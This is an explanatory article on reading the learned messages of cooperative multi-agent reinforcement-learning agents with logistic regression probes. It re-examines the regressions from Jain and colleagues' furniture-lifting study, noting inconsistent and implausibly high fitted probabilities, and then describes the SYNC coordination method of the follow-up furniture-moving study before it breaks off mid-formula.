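# Reading the learned messages of cooperative reinforcement-learning agents with logistic regression

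## Learned signals and how a logistic probe reads them

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. Each agent usually perceives only part of its surroundings, so designers often add a channel for the agents to send each other signals. The designers do not assign meanings to these signals. If training succeeds, the agents come to use the channel in a regular way, but the researcher has only a complete log of the signals and no record of what they mean.

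Logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, is one way to work out what some of the agents' signals mean. The researcher fits an equation that relates the signals to facts in the simulator's records, such as whether an agent has the target in view, how far away the target is, or what the agent does next. The fitted coefficients are evidence about those meanings.

### Signals without preset meanings

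The usual formal model of cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a process in which each agent receives a local observation at every time step and picks an action using its own policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action. The agents' combined actions determine the next state of the world and the single reward that the whole team receives. Learning is harder than for a single agent, partly because each agent has to learn while the other agents' behaviour is still changing.

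In *Learning what to say and how precisely* (Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues, 2025), each agent composes a message from its private observation and broadcasts it, and every receiver adds the incoming messages to its own observation before it acts. According to *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oroojlooy and Hajinezhad, 2019), having agents share everything they observe is resource-intensive, and nobody knows in advance which information a good policy needs. In the approach the review calls "learn to communicate", the agents learn what to send, when and to whom.

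A message of this kind affects the world and the reward only through what a receiver does with it. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) explain that this makes a code hard to discover, because the agents must learn to send and interpret it together. If one agent happens to send a useful signal and the other misreads it, no reward follows, and the sender learns to avoid the signal.

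The philosopher David Lewis analysed this kind of coordination in 1969 with a signaling game, in which a sender observes the state of the world and emits a signal, and a receiver responds to it. Both gain if the response fits the state. Any consistent pairing of signals with states works, and once one is in place, neither party gains by departing from it. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi, 2023) gives the example of an agent that adopts the word "glud" for a box-shaped stone. The word is arbitrary, but the other agents now have to pick it up to work with the first one.

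An emergent message is a signal whose use the agents learned in training, without a designer assigning it. Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 publications on such signals in *Emergent Language*. What the signals refer to depends heavily on the training environment. In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) gave simulated agents up to 20 abstract symbols and a set of joint goals, such as getting a particular agent to move to a particular landmark. The agents came to use separate symbols for landmarks, actions and one another. When the world had only one landmark, they developed no symbol for it, because they had no other landmarks to distinguish it from.

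The absence of a signal can also carry information. Kapoor and colleagues penalised a speaker for every bit it sent about the location of a goal, and it sent an average of 0.25 bits for the most common location and almost 16 for the rarest. A listener in that system learns something even when it receives almost no bits, which is one reason to study the steps without a given signal as carefully as the steps with it.

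### Discrete symbols and message weights

A discrete symbol is one item from a finite list, with no values between items. Computers commonly store it as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the chosen item's position and zeros everywhere else. For example, the third of five symbols is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0).

Many systems send something else, a weighted mix over a small vocabulary. The sender's network computes a score s for each of the K items, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

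w_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s_1) + … + exp(s_K))

Each vocabulary item is a short vector of numbers that the agents learn. The message is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its share. *Two Body Problem* (Jain, Weihs and colleagues, 2019) used this form for two agents that had to find and lift a television together.

The share w_k is the message weight of item k. Writers on this subject usually use an agent's "internal weights" to mean these shares rather than the network's parameters, which engineers also call weights. The message weights change from one time step to the next, while the parameters stay fixed after training. With a vocabulary of two, the weights sum to 1, so a single number describes the whole message. For example, a weight of 0.9 on the first item leaves 0.1 for the second. Jain and colleagues warn that even agents with two vocabulary items may use the full continuous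 range to encode finer distinctions than a yes or a no.

Agents send mixes of symbols because neural networks learn from gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the error changes as a parameter changes, and training uses it to adjust each parameter in the direction that would reduce the error. A hard choice between symbols gives no useful gradient. *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation* (Vanneste, Vanneste et al., 2023) shows this for a one-bit message that is 1 when the network's output is above zero and 0 otherwise. A slight change in the output almost never changes the bit, so the derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is infinite. The receiver's error therefore can't be used to adjust the sender. A mix changes smoothly with the scores, so the gradient can pass from the receiver back through the message to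 the sender.

Designers can keep messages discrete and treat the message as one more action for the agent to learn from reward alone, but performance can suffer badly. In one game from Foerster and colleagues, each of two agents saw a handwritten digit and had to name the other's digit. They could send one bit per step, with four usable messages in all. Agents that learned from reward alone failed, while agents that passed gradients through the channel reached the best possible performance.

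A common compromise trains with a mix and switches to true symbols afterwards. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, supplied the most widely used tool. Their formula starts from the probability π of each item, adds random noise g to its logarithm, and divides by a temperature τ before applying the softmax:

y_k = exp((log π_k + g_k)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log π_j + g_j)/τ)

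The noise supplies the randomness of a real draw, and the temperature sets how close the result comes to a single symbol. For example, without noise, two symbols with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27 keep those shares at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the shares are about 0.88 and 0.12, and at 0.1 the first symbol has more than 0.999. Low temperatures make the gradients erratic, so designers often start with a high temperature and lower it during training.

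Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, took a different course. Their agents always send the item with the highest score, and extra connections that bypass the message carry the gradient around the hard choice. Anyone who wants to read the messages has to know which of these designs produced them:

| System | Message in training | Message after training |
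|---|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues | noisy number between 0 and 1 | one bit |
| Mordatch and Abbeel | noisy mix over up to 20 symbols | one symbol, drawn at random from the learned probabilities |
| Li and colleagues (one-hot version) | highest-scoring symbol | highest-scoring symbol |
| Jain and colleagues | weighted mix over the vocabulary | weighted mix over the vocabulary |

Discrete messages seem to be somewhat easier to interpret than continuous ones, but agents using them do worse on some tasks. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) compares the two in four agents that exchanged messages about colliding objects, with 20 training runs for each kind of message. Both kinds did about equally well on the task. The experimenters then blanked out one part of the message at a time and measured how far the damage was confined to the property that the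 part appeared to encode. Discrete messages scored moderately higher on this measure, at 0.807 compared with 0.722 for continuous ones. In experiments by Li and colleagues, agents got higher rewards with continuous messages than with discrete ones in a lever-pulling game and a hunting game, but one-hot symbols did about as well as continuous messages when simulated robots had to carry a package together.

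When Foerster and colleagues added noise to their continuous channel, the messages formed two separate clusters, which is effectively a two-symbol code. *CtD* (2026), a paper on how agents learn to combine concepts, therefore probably overstates the case when it treats a continuous channel as ruling out a discrete language. A researcher can check for such clusters with a histogram of the message weights before deciding whether to treat the weights as symbols or as quantities.

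### Inspection by eye

People have practical reasons to want these messages decoded. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) mentions finding faults, assessing performance and building trust, and notes that humans who monitor agents will want to know why the agents make the decisions they do. Decoding also helps people work alongside agents. Li and colleagues built a way for a person to send discrete messages to the agents, which is hard to do well without some idea of what the symbols do. A large vocabulary makes this harder, because a string of 32 bits allows about four billion messages, far more than anyone could learn.

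Lowe and colleagues also surveyed how researchers decoded the messages. Every paper they looked at reported success at the task or the gain in reward from adding a channel. It was equally common to inspect the messages by eye, usually by plotting which messages the agents sent in which situations. This can work very well in small worlds. Foerster and colleagues, for example, trained agents on a riddle in which prisoners enter a room one at a time, in random order, and can communicate only through a light switch. They go free if one of them correctly announces that everyone has visited. For three prisoners, the researchers sampled 1,000 episodes and drew the agents' strategy as a decision tree. The tree fully translated the code, showing that after the second day the position of the switch recorded whether one prisoner or two had already been in the room.

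Nobody can draw such a tree for a photorealistic apartment. Lowe and colleagues observe that, for larger worlds, papers simply showed some messages next to inputs they often occurred with. Such examples can suggest a meaning, but readers can't learn from them how often the pattern fails, or whether the message tracks the target itself or something that tends to accompany it, such as standing still. A regression uses every recorded step and quantifies the pattern.

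### The logistic probe

A probe is a simple model that predicts a chosen variable from the agents' messages or from the hidden activity of their networks. Researchers fit it after the agents are trained, and fitting it does not change the agents. The variable is often a world-state variable, meaning a fact that the simulator records, such as whether the target is visible. It can also be the agent's next action.

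A logistic probe handles variables with two values. Let p be the probability that the answer is yes. The odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4, or "four to one". The natural logarithm of the odds is the log-odds. The model sets the log-odds equal to a weighted sum of the inputs:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

The inputs x are properties of the message, such as whether it is symbol A or how much weight it puts on the first vocabulary item. Log-odds can take any value, so the sum on the right always corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1. If the sum is z, the probability is p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Fitting the model means choosing the values of β that make the recorded outcomes most probable.

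The first of these values, β₀, is the intercept, the log-odds when every input is zero. Each of the others is a coefficient, the change in the log-odds when its input increases by one unit and the other inputs stay fixed. Raising e to the power of the coefficient gives the odds ratio, the factor by which that increase multiplies the odds. A coefficient of zero means an odds ratio of 1 and no association, and a negative coefficient means the odds fall as the input rises.

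In a hypothetical example, a researcher logs 200 time steps from an agent and records whether the target was visible to it at each step. The agent sends symbol A in half of the steps.

| | Target visible | Target not visible |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with symbol A | 80 | 20 |
| Steps without symbol A | 20 | 80 |

With A, the odds that the target is visible are 80/20 = 4. Without A they are 20/80 = 0.25. The odds ratio is 4/0.25 = 16. Now let x be 1 when the agent sends A and 0 when it does not. The intercept is the log-odds without A, log 0.25 = −1.39, and the coefficient is log 16 = 2.77:

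log-odds that the target is visible = −1.39 + 2.77x

Setting x to 1 gives log-odds of about 1.39, which converts back to a probability of 0.8. The probability that the target is visible rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so it is four times as likely to be visible, even though the odds ratio is 16.

The units need more care when the input is a message weight. Suppose x is now the weight on the first of two vocabulary items, and the fit happens to give the same two numbers. The coefficient of 2.77 means that going from a weight of 0 to a weight of 1 multiplies the odds by about 16. A rise of 0.1 multiplies them by only about 1.32. If the agent's weights always stay between 0.4 and 0.6, the largest difference between its messages multiplies the odds by about 1.74, and the factor of 16 compares messages it never sent. The intercept also describes a message it never sent, one with a weight of 0. Adding the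 weight on the second item as another input gives no new information, since it is always 1 minus the weight on the first. Using it instead of the first weight would change the coefficient to −2.77.

### Two directions of prediction

The model above predicts the state of the world from the message, which suits someone who overhears a message and wants to know what is going on. A researcher can also predict the message from the state of the world, for example by estimating how likely the agent is to send A when the target is visible, to describe which messages the agent tends to send in each situation.

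In the invented table both probabilities are 80 percent only because the table is symmetrical. Suppose the agent moves to a larger building where the target is visible in just 50 of 1,000 steps, but still sends A in 80 percent of the steps in which the target is visible and 20 percent of the others. It now sends A in 40 of those 50 steps and in 190 of the remaining 950. The target is therefore visible in 40 of the 230 steps with an A, about 17 percent. A listener who took A to mean "target in view" would now be wrong most of the time, even though the agent behaves as before, because the base rate (how often the target is visible whatever the message) has changed.

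The odds ratio is still 16. For one yes-or-no signal and one yes-or-no fact, it is the same whether the model predicts the fact from the signal or the signal from the fact, and a shift in the base rate alone does not change it. In the model that predicts the world from the message, the shift lowers the intercept from −1.39 to −4.33. The odds ratio's stability makes it useful for comparing codes across environments, but even when the coefficient is large, a reader also needs the intercept or the base rate to judge how far to trust a single message. If a model has more inputs, or the message is a weight rather than a symbol, the two directions may give different coefficients.

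Some measures, such as the context independence score that Lowe and colleagues describe, combine the two. For each concept, the score uses the message that best predicts that concept and multiplies the probability of the concept given the message by the probability of the message given the concept. It then averages these products over all concepts. For the concept "target visible", the product is 0.64 in the original table and about 0.14 in the larger building.

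### Signaling and listening

All these calculations concern the sender, and Lowe and colleagues introduced two terms to distinguish the sender's side from the receiver's. An agent shows positive signaling if the messages it sends are statistically related to its observations or actions, whether or not any other agent uses the messages. An agent shows positive listening if some message from another agent makes it behave differently than an empty message would. The comparison holds the receiver's observation fixed, so only the message can account for the difference.

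Peters and colleagues use the second term more loosely, to include an agent that processes a message and then disregards it. This would be hard to confirm from behaviour alone, since such an agent may act exactly like one that ignored the message from the start. The advantage of the stricter definition is that an experimenter can test for it by changing the message.

The coefficient of 2.77 in the invented example is evidence of positive signaling because it links what the agent sends to what it sees. It contains no information about the receiver. Lowe and colleagues trained agents whose messages predicted their own next actions but had almost no effect on other agents.

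## Regressions in the furniture-lifting study

Logistic regression has been used to read learned messages since 2019, when Jain and colleagues trained two simulated agents to find a television and lift it together. They fitted three regressions to the agents' messages and published the coefficients with standard errors, so readers can recompute what the models imply. The signs of the main coefficients hold up well, but some of the probabilities can't be right as they stand.

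### The task

Jain and colleagues used 30 living rooms from AI2-THOR, a simulator of photorealistic furnished rooms, with 20 for training and 10 for testing. Each episode starts with the television and both agents at random places in one room. Each agent sees the room only through its own camera. At each time step it chooses one of five actions: move ahead 25 centimetres, turn left 90 degrees, turn right 90 degrees, pass (stand still) or pick up.

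A pickup works only if three conditions hold:

- Both agents are within 1.5 metres of the television and looking directly at it.
- The agents are at least a minimum distance apart.
- Both agents choose the pickup action in the same time step.

The regressions cover the harder of two versions of the task. In it, the agents must stand at least eight steps apart, or 2 metres along the grid they move on, which roughly means standing on opposite sides of the television. The easier version has no minimum distance.

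Each agent earns 1 point for a successful lift. It loses 0.01 for every step, 0.02 for a failed action such as walking into a wall, and 0.1 for a failed pickup. The episode fails if the agents have not lifted the television after 250 steps each.

An agent is penalized for trying to lift too early, so it needs information about whether its partner is ready. It can get this from the message channel or from its camera, which shows the partner as a coloured capsule. Jain and colleagues call these explicit and implicit communication, and they trained separate pairs of agents with both, with each alone, and with neither.

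### The network and its two rounds of messages

The two agents share all their network parameters except for eight numbers that identify which agent is which. At every time step, each agent goes through the same sequence:

1. A four-layer image network turns the camera picture, 84 by 84 pixels in colour, into 1,024 numbers.
2. A recurrent unit combines these with the agent's identifying numbers and its memory of earlier steps. The result is a list of 512 numbers, which Jain and colleagues call the agent's belief.
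3. In the talk round, each agent sends a message computed from its belief, then updates the belief using its partner's message.
4. In the reply round, each agent sends a second message computed from the updated belief, then updates the belief again.
5. A final layer turns the belief into a probability for each of the five actions.

If h is the belief, the message m that an agent sends is

m = V · softmax(Wh + b)

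The softmax produces the message weights, and V holds the vocabulary, in which each item is a list of eight numbers. The receiver joins the message to its own belief, passes both through two small layers, and adds the result to the belief:

h_new = h + ReLU(W₂ · ReLU(W₁[h; m] + b₁) + b₂)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The talk and reply rounds each have their own parameters and vocabulary, so a weight of 0.9 in one round may be unrelated to a weight of 0.9 in the other.

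For the regressions, Jain and colleagues used agents with two vocabulary items in each round, so four numbers describe everything the agents send in a time step. These are the weights on the first item, with t₀ and t₁ for the talk weights of agents 0 and 1, and r₀ and r₁ for their reply weights.

The order of the rounds limits what each message can be about. A talk message can depend only on the sender's own view and on earlier events. A reply can also depend on the talk message the partner has just sent, so it is the first message in a time step that can reflect both agents' current views. This makes replies more natural than talk messages for agreeing on when to lift.

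### From one episode to three models

Jain and colleagues started by plotting the four message weights over a single episode, marking the steps in which an agent was looking at the television, was within 2 metres of it, or tried to pick it up. When agent 0 began to see the television, its talk weight rose and stayed high until the end of the episode. When the agents tried to lift the television, both reply weights were small. The researchers guessed from this that the agents use the talk round to signal that they are near the television or see it, and small reply weights to coordinate the lift.

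One episode could easily mislead, so they tested the idea on 2,687 episodes in the training rooms. Each time step counted as one observation, for a total of 143,401. They treated the two agents as largely interchangeable and modelled only agent 0, although the identifying numbers could let the agents develop somewhat different habits.

The distance model predicts whether agent 0 is within 2 metres of the television:

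log-odds = 0.35 + 1.23t₀ − 0.35r₀

The sighting model predicts whether agent 0 sees the television and is within 1.5 metres of it:

log-odds = 0.88 + 0.59t₀ − 1.10r₀

The pickup model predicts whether agent 0 will attempt a pickup in the same time step. It uses all four weights and adds the larger of the two reply weights as a fifth input:

log-odds = 1.06 − 0.01t₀ − 0.04r₀ + 0.00t₁ − 0.03r₁ − 1.09 max(r₀, r₁)

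Jain and colleagues then fitted the same three models to 201,738 steps from 1,333 episodes in the ten unseen rooms. The table shows both sets of estimates, with standard errors in brackets.

| Model | Term | Training rooms | Unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | intercept | 0.35 (0.013) | 0.07 (0.033) |
| | t₀ | 1.23 (0.019) | 1.29 (0.027) |
| | r₀ | −0.35 (0.013) | −0.14 (0.031) |
| Sighting | intercept | 0.88 (0.013) | 0.65 (0.041) |
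| | t₀ | 0.59 (0.015) | 0.57 (0.027) |
| | r₀ | −1.10 (0.013) | −0.88 (0.042) |
| Pickup | intercept | 1.06 (0.012) | 1.15 (0.037) |
| | t₀ | −0.01 (0.007) | 0.00 (0.009) |
| | r₀ | −0.04 (0.006) | −0.04 (0.009) |
| | t₁ | 0.00 (0.007) | −0.01 (0.009) |
| | r₁ | −0.03 (0.006) | −0.04 (0.011) |
| | max(r₀, r₁) | −1.09 (0.021) | −1.17 (0.041) |

Steps from the same episode resemble one another, so the researchers estimated the standard errors with a bootstrap, which refits a model many times on resampled data. These standard errors are small compared with the main coefficients. For example, the 95 percent interval for the talk coefficient in the distance model runs from about 1.19 to 1.27.

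All the large coefficients keep their signs in the unseen rooms, and the talk coefficients barely change. This is good evidence that the agents did not learn a separate code for each training room. Some other estimates move by much more than their standard errors. The intercepts of the distance and sighting models fall, which would make sense if agents spend a smaller share of their time near the television in unseen rooms. Episodes in those rooms lasted about 151 steps on average, compared with 53 in the training rooms.

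The plot also marked the time steps in which the agents were at least eight steps apart. None of the three models includes whether the agents were this far apart, even though a successful pickup depends on it.

### From coefficients to probabilities

The coefficients are easier to judge as probabilities. In the distance model, with both of agent 0's weights at 0, the log-odds are 0.35, and the probability is 1/(1 + exp(−0.35)), or 0.59. Raising the talk weight to 1 brings the log-odds to 1.58 and the probability to 0.83. The same calculation for the other extreme messages gives these results for the training rooms:

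| Talk weight t₀ | Reply weight r₀ | Within 2 m | Sees it within 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

The increase from 0.59 to 0.83 is real but not decisive. If these probabilities are right, an eavesdropper guessing whether agent 0 was within 2 metres of the television would do best to guess "yes" whatever the message, because the probability never falls below one half. The small standard errors mean that Jain and colleagues measured the association precisely, not that it is strong.

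The agents may not use the full range of weights. If the talk weight varied only between 0.2 and 0.8, with the reply weight at 0, the probability of being within 2 metres would rise from 0.64 to 0.79.

The talk coefficient is about twice as large in the distance model as in the sighting model, while the reply coefficient is about three times as large in the sighting model. So the talk weight seems to track closeness more than a clear view from within lifting range, and the reply weight seems to track the clear view more. Jain and colleagues left open whether the talk round signals closeness or visibility. Their models can't fully settle this, because the sighting model both adds the requirement to see the television and shortens the distance. A fourth model that predicted visibility alone would have been more informative.

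One comparison in the table is impossible. An agent that sees the television from within 1.5 metres is also within 2 metres of it, so the second event must be at least as likely as the first. Yet at zero weights the probabilities are 0.71 for seeing it within 1.5 metres and 0.59 for being within 2 metres. In the unseen rooms they are 0.66 and 0.52. Separate regressions don't have to give consistent probabilities, and they can be wrong for messages that the agents rarely send. The error may therefore be harmless, but it is a reason to distrust the exact probabilities.

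### The larger of the two reply weights

The pickup model is the most interesting of the three because it includes the partner's messages. Four of its coefficients are close to zero, and the only large one is for max(r₀, r₁), the larger of the two reply weights. Jain and colleagues interpret this coefficient in the usual way, saying that a smaller maximum goes with a higher probability of a pickup when the other values are fixed.

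This interpretation does not work, because the other values include r₀ and r₁. If both reply weights stay fixed, their maximum does too, so the coefficient of −1.09 has no separate meaning. To see what the model implies, a reader has to change the reply weights and update every term that contains them.

Suppose that agent 0 has the larger reply weight. Raising r₀ then changes both its own term and the maximum, so the log-odds change at a rate of −0.04 − 1.09 = −1.13 per unit. Raising r₁ affects only its own term, at a rate of −0.03, until it overtakes r₀. From then on r₁ is the one that matters, at a rate of −1.12. With both talk weights at 0, the model gives:

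| Reply weight r₀ | Reply weight r₁ | Log-odds | Probability of a pickup by agent 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.10 | 47.5% |
| 0 | 1 | −0.06 | 48.5% |
| 1 | 0 | −0.07 | 48.3% |
| 0 | 0 | 1.06 | 74.3% |

The odds of a pickup rise by a factor of about 3.2 when both agents lower their reply weights, but barely change when only one does. This is what one would expect if a small reply weight signals readiness, because the task requires both agents to act together. Jain and colleagues' conclusion that the agents coordinate by making both weights small still holds after the correction.

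The coefficients on the two weights, r₀ and r₁, are close to zero, and the coefficient on max(r₀, r₁) is large and negative. This is the pattern for a rule that both weights must be small. The same terms could also have described a code in which one low weight is enough, because the smaller weight equals r₀ + r₁ − max(r₀, r₁). The coefficients on r₀ and r₁ would then have been equal and negative, and the coefficient on the maximum would have been positive and of the same size.

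The association between agent 0's action and the weight that agent 1 sent may also be evidence of positive listening, or both agents may be reacting to the same situation. If they are both standing in front of the television, agent 1 may send a small weight and agent 0 may lift, whether or not agent 0 used the message. The weight that agent 0 itself sends is hard to interpret for a similar reason, because the same layers of its network help produce both its messages and its actions.

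### A mismatch with the base rate

The probabilities in the pickup model are far too high. Because the message weights lie between 0 and 1, the formula can only give probabilities from about 0.47, when all the weights are 1, to about 0.74, when both reply weights are 0. If the formula were right, agent 0 would try to lift the television in roughly half of its steps or more, even from the other side of the room.

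The agents attempted pickups far less often than the pickup model predicts. In the unseen rooms, Jain and colleagues report an average of 2.9 failed pickups per episode, counting both agents, and success in 59 percent of episodes. Each success adds one pickup by each agent, so a pair makes about 4.1 attempts per episode, or about two per agent. Episodes average 151 steps, so an agent attempts a pickup in about 1.3 percent of its steps. The version of the model for the unseen rooms never gives a probability below 47 percent, which would mean at least 71 attempts per agent. The rewards are also inconsistent with this, because seventy failed pickups would lower one agent's reward by 7 points, but the average reward in these episodes was −2.7.

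Those averages describe agents that could both see and message each other. The paper does not state outright that the regressions used the same agents, but the episode length suggests they did. Agents that could only exchange messages, with a vocabulary of two, failed about two thirds of the time. Every failure lasts 250 steps, so their episodes would have averaged more than 151 steps.

An ordinary logistic regression with an intercept can't miss the base rate like this. The fitted coefficients are the ones with the highest log-likelihood, which King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, write as the sum of log p over the cases where the event happened, plus the sum of log(1 − p) over the cases where it did not. At the highest point, a small change in the intercept makes no difference to the total, which requires that

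Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0

Here yᵢ is 1 if step i has a pickup and 0 if it does not, and pᵢ is the fitted probability. Lecture notes from Johns Hopkins explain the condition as meaning that the observed number of successes equals the expected number. The average fitted probability must therefore equal the share of steps with a pickup, which is 0.013, so the fitted probabilities can't all be above 0.47. Rare events are known to bias logistic regression, but King and Zeng found that this bias makes the estimated probabilities too small.

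Judging from the printed tables, the researchers probably adjusted the data in some way that they did not describe. The appendix names the software and the bootstrap but mentions no reweighting or rescaling.

Reweighting is one candidate. When an event is rare, analysts sometimes keep every case in which it happened and only a sample of the others, or give the rare cases extra weight. The model then learns the wrong base rate. van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, showed that balancing the data in this way makes logistic models strongly overestimate the probability of the rarer outcome. According to *Rare Events*, a set of notes on King and Zeng's methods, such sampling affects only the intercept, and an analyst can correct it with

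corrected intercept = fitted intercept − log[((1 − τ)/τ) · (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))]

where τ is the true share of events and ȳ is their share in the sample. If Jain and colleagues had balanced pickups and other steps equally, then ȳ would be 0.5 and τ about 0.013, and the correction would lower the intercept by about 4.3. In the unseen rooms, the probability of a pickup would then be about 4 percent when both reply weights are 0 and a little over 1 percent when both are 1.

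But equal balancing would require the fitted probabilities to average 0.5, which is close to the lowest value the model can produce. The larger reply weight would therefore have to average more than 0.9 over the whole balanced sample and at least about 0.8 over the pickups, which make up half of it. That does not fit well with the plotted episode, where both reply weights were small when the agents tried to lift.

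Rescaling is another candidate. Suppose the researchers divided each message weight by its standard deviation before fitting the model, and that this made the numbers four or five times larger. The coefficients would then describe smaller changes in the original weights. The probability of a pickup would still be about 76 percent with both reply weights at 0, but it would fall to around 1 percent with both at 1. (If they had also subtracted the mean, the intercept would describe an average step, and 76 percent would again be far too high.)

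If balancing is the explanation, small reply weights make a rare action somewhat less rare, but if rescaling is, they nearly determine whether an agent lifts. The tables do not show which explanation is right, if either is. The relationship has the same sign under both, so it is much safer to say that small reply weights go with pickups than to say how likely a pickup is after a given message.

### The expert that the agents imitated

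Jain and colleagues say the agents send messages when they observe the television or intend to interact with it. The training method makes observation and intention hard to separate.

Learning from reward alone did not work. An agent often needs more than 60 actions to reach the television, and it gets no positive reward until both agents lift together, so it almost never succeeds by chance. The researchers therefore wrote an expert program for the agents to imitate. The expert has the full map of the room. If both agents see the television, are within 1.5 metres of it and stand far enough apart, the expert has both pick it up. Otherwise, it finds the two viewing positions that are far enough apart and take the fewest total steps to reach, and it moves each agent one step closer to its position.

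During the first 10,000 of the 100,000 training episodes, the agents' actions came from a mixture of the expert's policy and their own, with the expert's share falling from 90 percent to zero. After that, the agents chose all their own actions, but the training objective combined reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from what the expert would do. Training shaped the agents' messages only through their effect on the agents' actions and rewards.

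An agent that has learned the expert's rule well picks up the television when it sees it from nearby and its partner is also in position. Because lifting depends on seeing, a message that depended only on what the sender sees would also help predict pickups, and a message that depended only on the sender's next action would also help predict sightings. The negative reply coefficients in the sighting and pickup models are therefore compatible with a message that means "I see it", "I will lift", or a request for the partner to lift.

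Some time steps could help tell the first two apart. Suppose agent 0 is standing in front of the television while its partner is still crossing the room, so the expert would not lift yet. If a small reply weight means "I see it", agent 0 should already be sending one, but if it means "I will lift", agent 0 should wait. A regression on these steps alone, or one with visibility and distance as inputs alongside the messages, would show whether the reply weight predicts pickups any better than the situation does. None of the three models does either.

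Separating "I will lift" from "we are both in position" is harder, because the expert lifts exactly when both agents are in position. An agent that copied the expert perfectly would never provide a case in which the two differ, but the agents' mistakes can. In the unseen rooms, the agents made 2.9 failed pickups per episode and spent another 0.3 steps per episode both in position without lifting together. Over 1,333 episodes, that would be roughly 3,900 failed attempts and 400 missed chances. If reply weights were small before the failed attempts but not during the missed chances, they would seem to follow the agents' actions rather than their positions.

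### Runs without messages

The regressions describe what the agents send. To test whether communication helps, Jain and colleagues compared agents trained with and without the channel. In the harder task and in unseen rooms, agents that could see each other succeeded only moderately more often when they could also send messages. When they couldn't see each other, messages made a dramatic difference. This makes sense if sight and messages give an agent roughly the same information about where its partner is and whether it is ready.

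The success rate misses part of the benefit, because agents can also succeed by walking to the television and trying again and again until they happen to lift at the same time. Failed pickups reveal this strategy. The paper and the slides by Jain and colleagues show what happened when different pairs of agents started from identical positions:

| | Sight and messages | Sight only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
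| First starting position | 86 steps, 0 failed pickups | 165 steps, 6 failed pickups | no lift in 250 steps |
| Second starting position | 17 steps, 0 failed pickups | 72 steps, 4 failed pickups | 217 steps, 23 failed pickups |

The researchers picked these single episodes as illustrations, so they show what the strategies look like rather than how large the average benefit is. Jain, Weihs and colleagues (2020) provide better numbers in a later paper, *A Cordial Sync*. They again trained agents on the harder version, this time only with partners that were invisible to each other, and tested them in 1,000 episodes.

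| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Successful episodes | 15.0% | 44.9% |
| Failed pickups per episode | 25.2 | 8.9 |
| Missed chances to lift per episode | 6.5 | 1.4 |
| Average length in steps | 229.5 | 174.1 |

These agents could not see each other, so such a large improvement is hard to explain unless the receivers were using the messages. This is evidence of positive listening, which the coefficients could not provide. Failed pickups and missed chances also fell, which suggests that the messages help the agents time the lift as well as find the television. This is consistent with what Jain and colleagues concluded about the reply round. However, the agents without messages lacked both the talk round and the reply round, so the comparison can't show how much each round contributed.

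## Regressions in the furniture-moving study

The agents in the furniture-lifting study had to act together only at the end of an episode. In the follow-up, *A Cordial Sync*, Jain and colleagues had two agents carry a television across a room, which requires compatible actions at every step. They again fitted three logistic regressions to the messages. The coefficients are much larger than in the earlier study, but some of the association between replies and actions comes from the design, because the reply messages feed directly into the part of the network that selects actions.

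### The carrying task

Each episode starts with both agents holding the television. They have 250 steps to bring it to a TV stand elsewhere in the living room. At each step an agent chooses one of 13 actions:

- four that affect only the agent itself (move ahead, turn left, turn right, pass)
- four that move the television and both agents together
- four that move the television while the agents stay in place
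- one that rotates the television

Both agents must choose from the same group, or both actions fail. If they choose from the first group, at least one must pass, so only one agent can reposition itself at a time. To move the television, they must choose the same direction in the room, which may be "ahead" for one agent and "left" for the other. Only 16 of the 169 pairs of actions are compatible at any moment, and even a compatible pair fails if something is in the way.

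Each agent earns 1 point whenever the television gets closer to the stand than it has been so far in the episode. The penalties for each step and for failed actions are the same as in the lifting study. Unlike the lifting agents, these agents have no expert program to imitate.

### How the replies help select the actions

Agents that choose their actions independently can't coordinate well on a task like this. Suppose one agent should turn while the other passes, and it doesn't matter which agent does which. If each agent turns with probability one half, both turn in a quarter of the steps, and both actions fail. In another quarter, both pass and achieve nothing.

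Jain and colleagues addressed this with a method they call SYNC, which they added to the network from the lifting study. At every step:

1. The agents exchange a talk message and a reply message and update their beliefs, as before. Each message is now 16 numbers long.
2. A small network, identical in both agents, takes the two reply messages as input and produces a probability α for each of m joint patterns of action. The main version has 13 patterns.
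3. The agents use a shared stream of random numbers to draw a pattern from these probabilities, so both always draw the same one.
4. Each agent has a separate policy for each pattern, computed from its own belief. It samples its action from the policy for the pattern they drew.

If p_j and q_j are the two agents' policies for pattern j, the probability of a pair of actions is

P(a₁, a₂) = Σ_j α_j · p_j(a₁) · q_j(a₂)

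Two patterns solve the turning problem. In one, agent 1 turns and agent 2 passes, and in the other they swap roles. With α at 0.5 for each, the agents never clash.

Jain and colleagues also added a coordination loss to the training. If C is the set of compatible pairs, the loss is

−β · (1/|C|) · Σ log P(a₁, a₂), summed over the pairs in C

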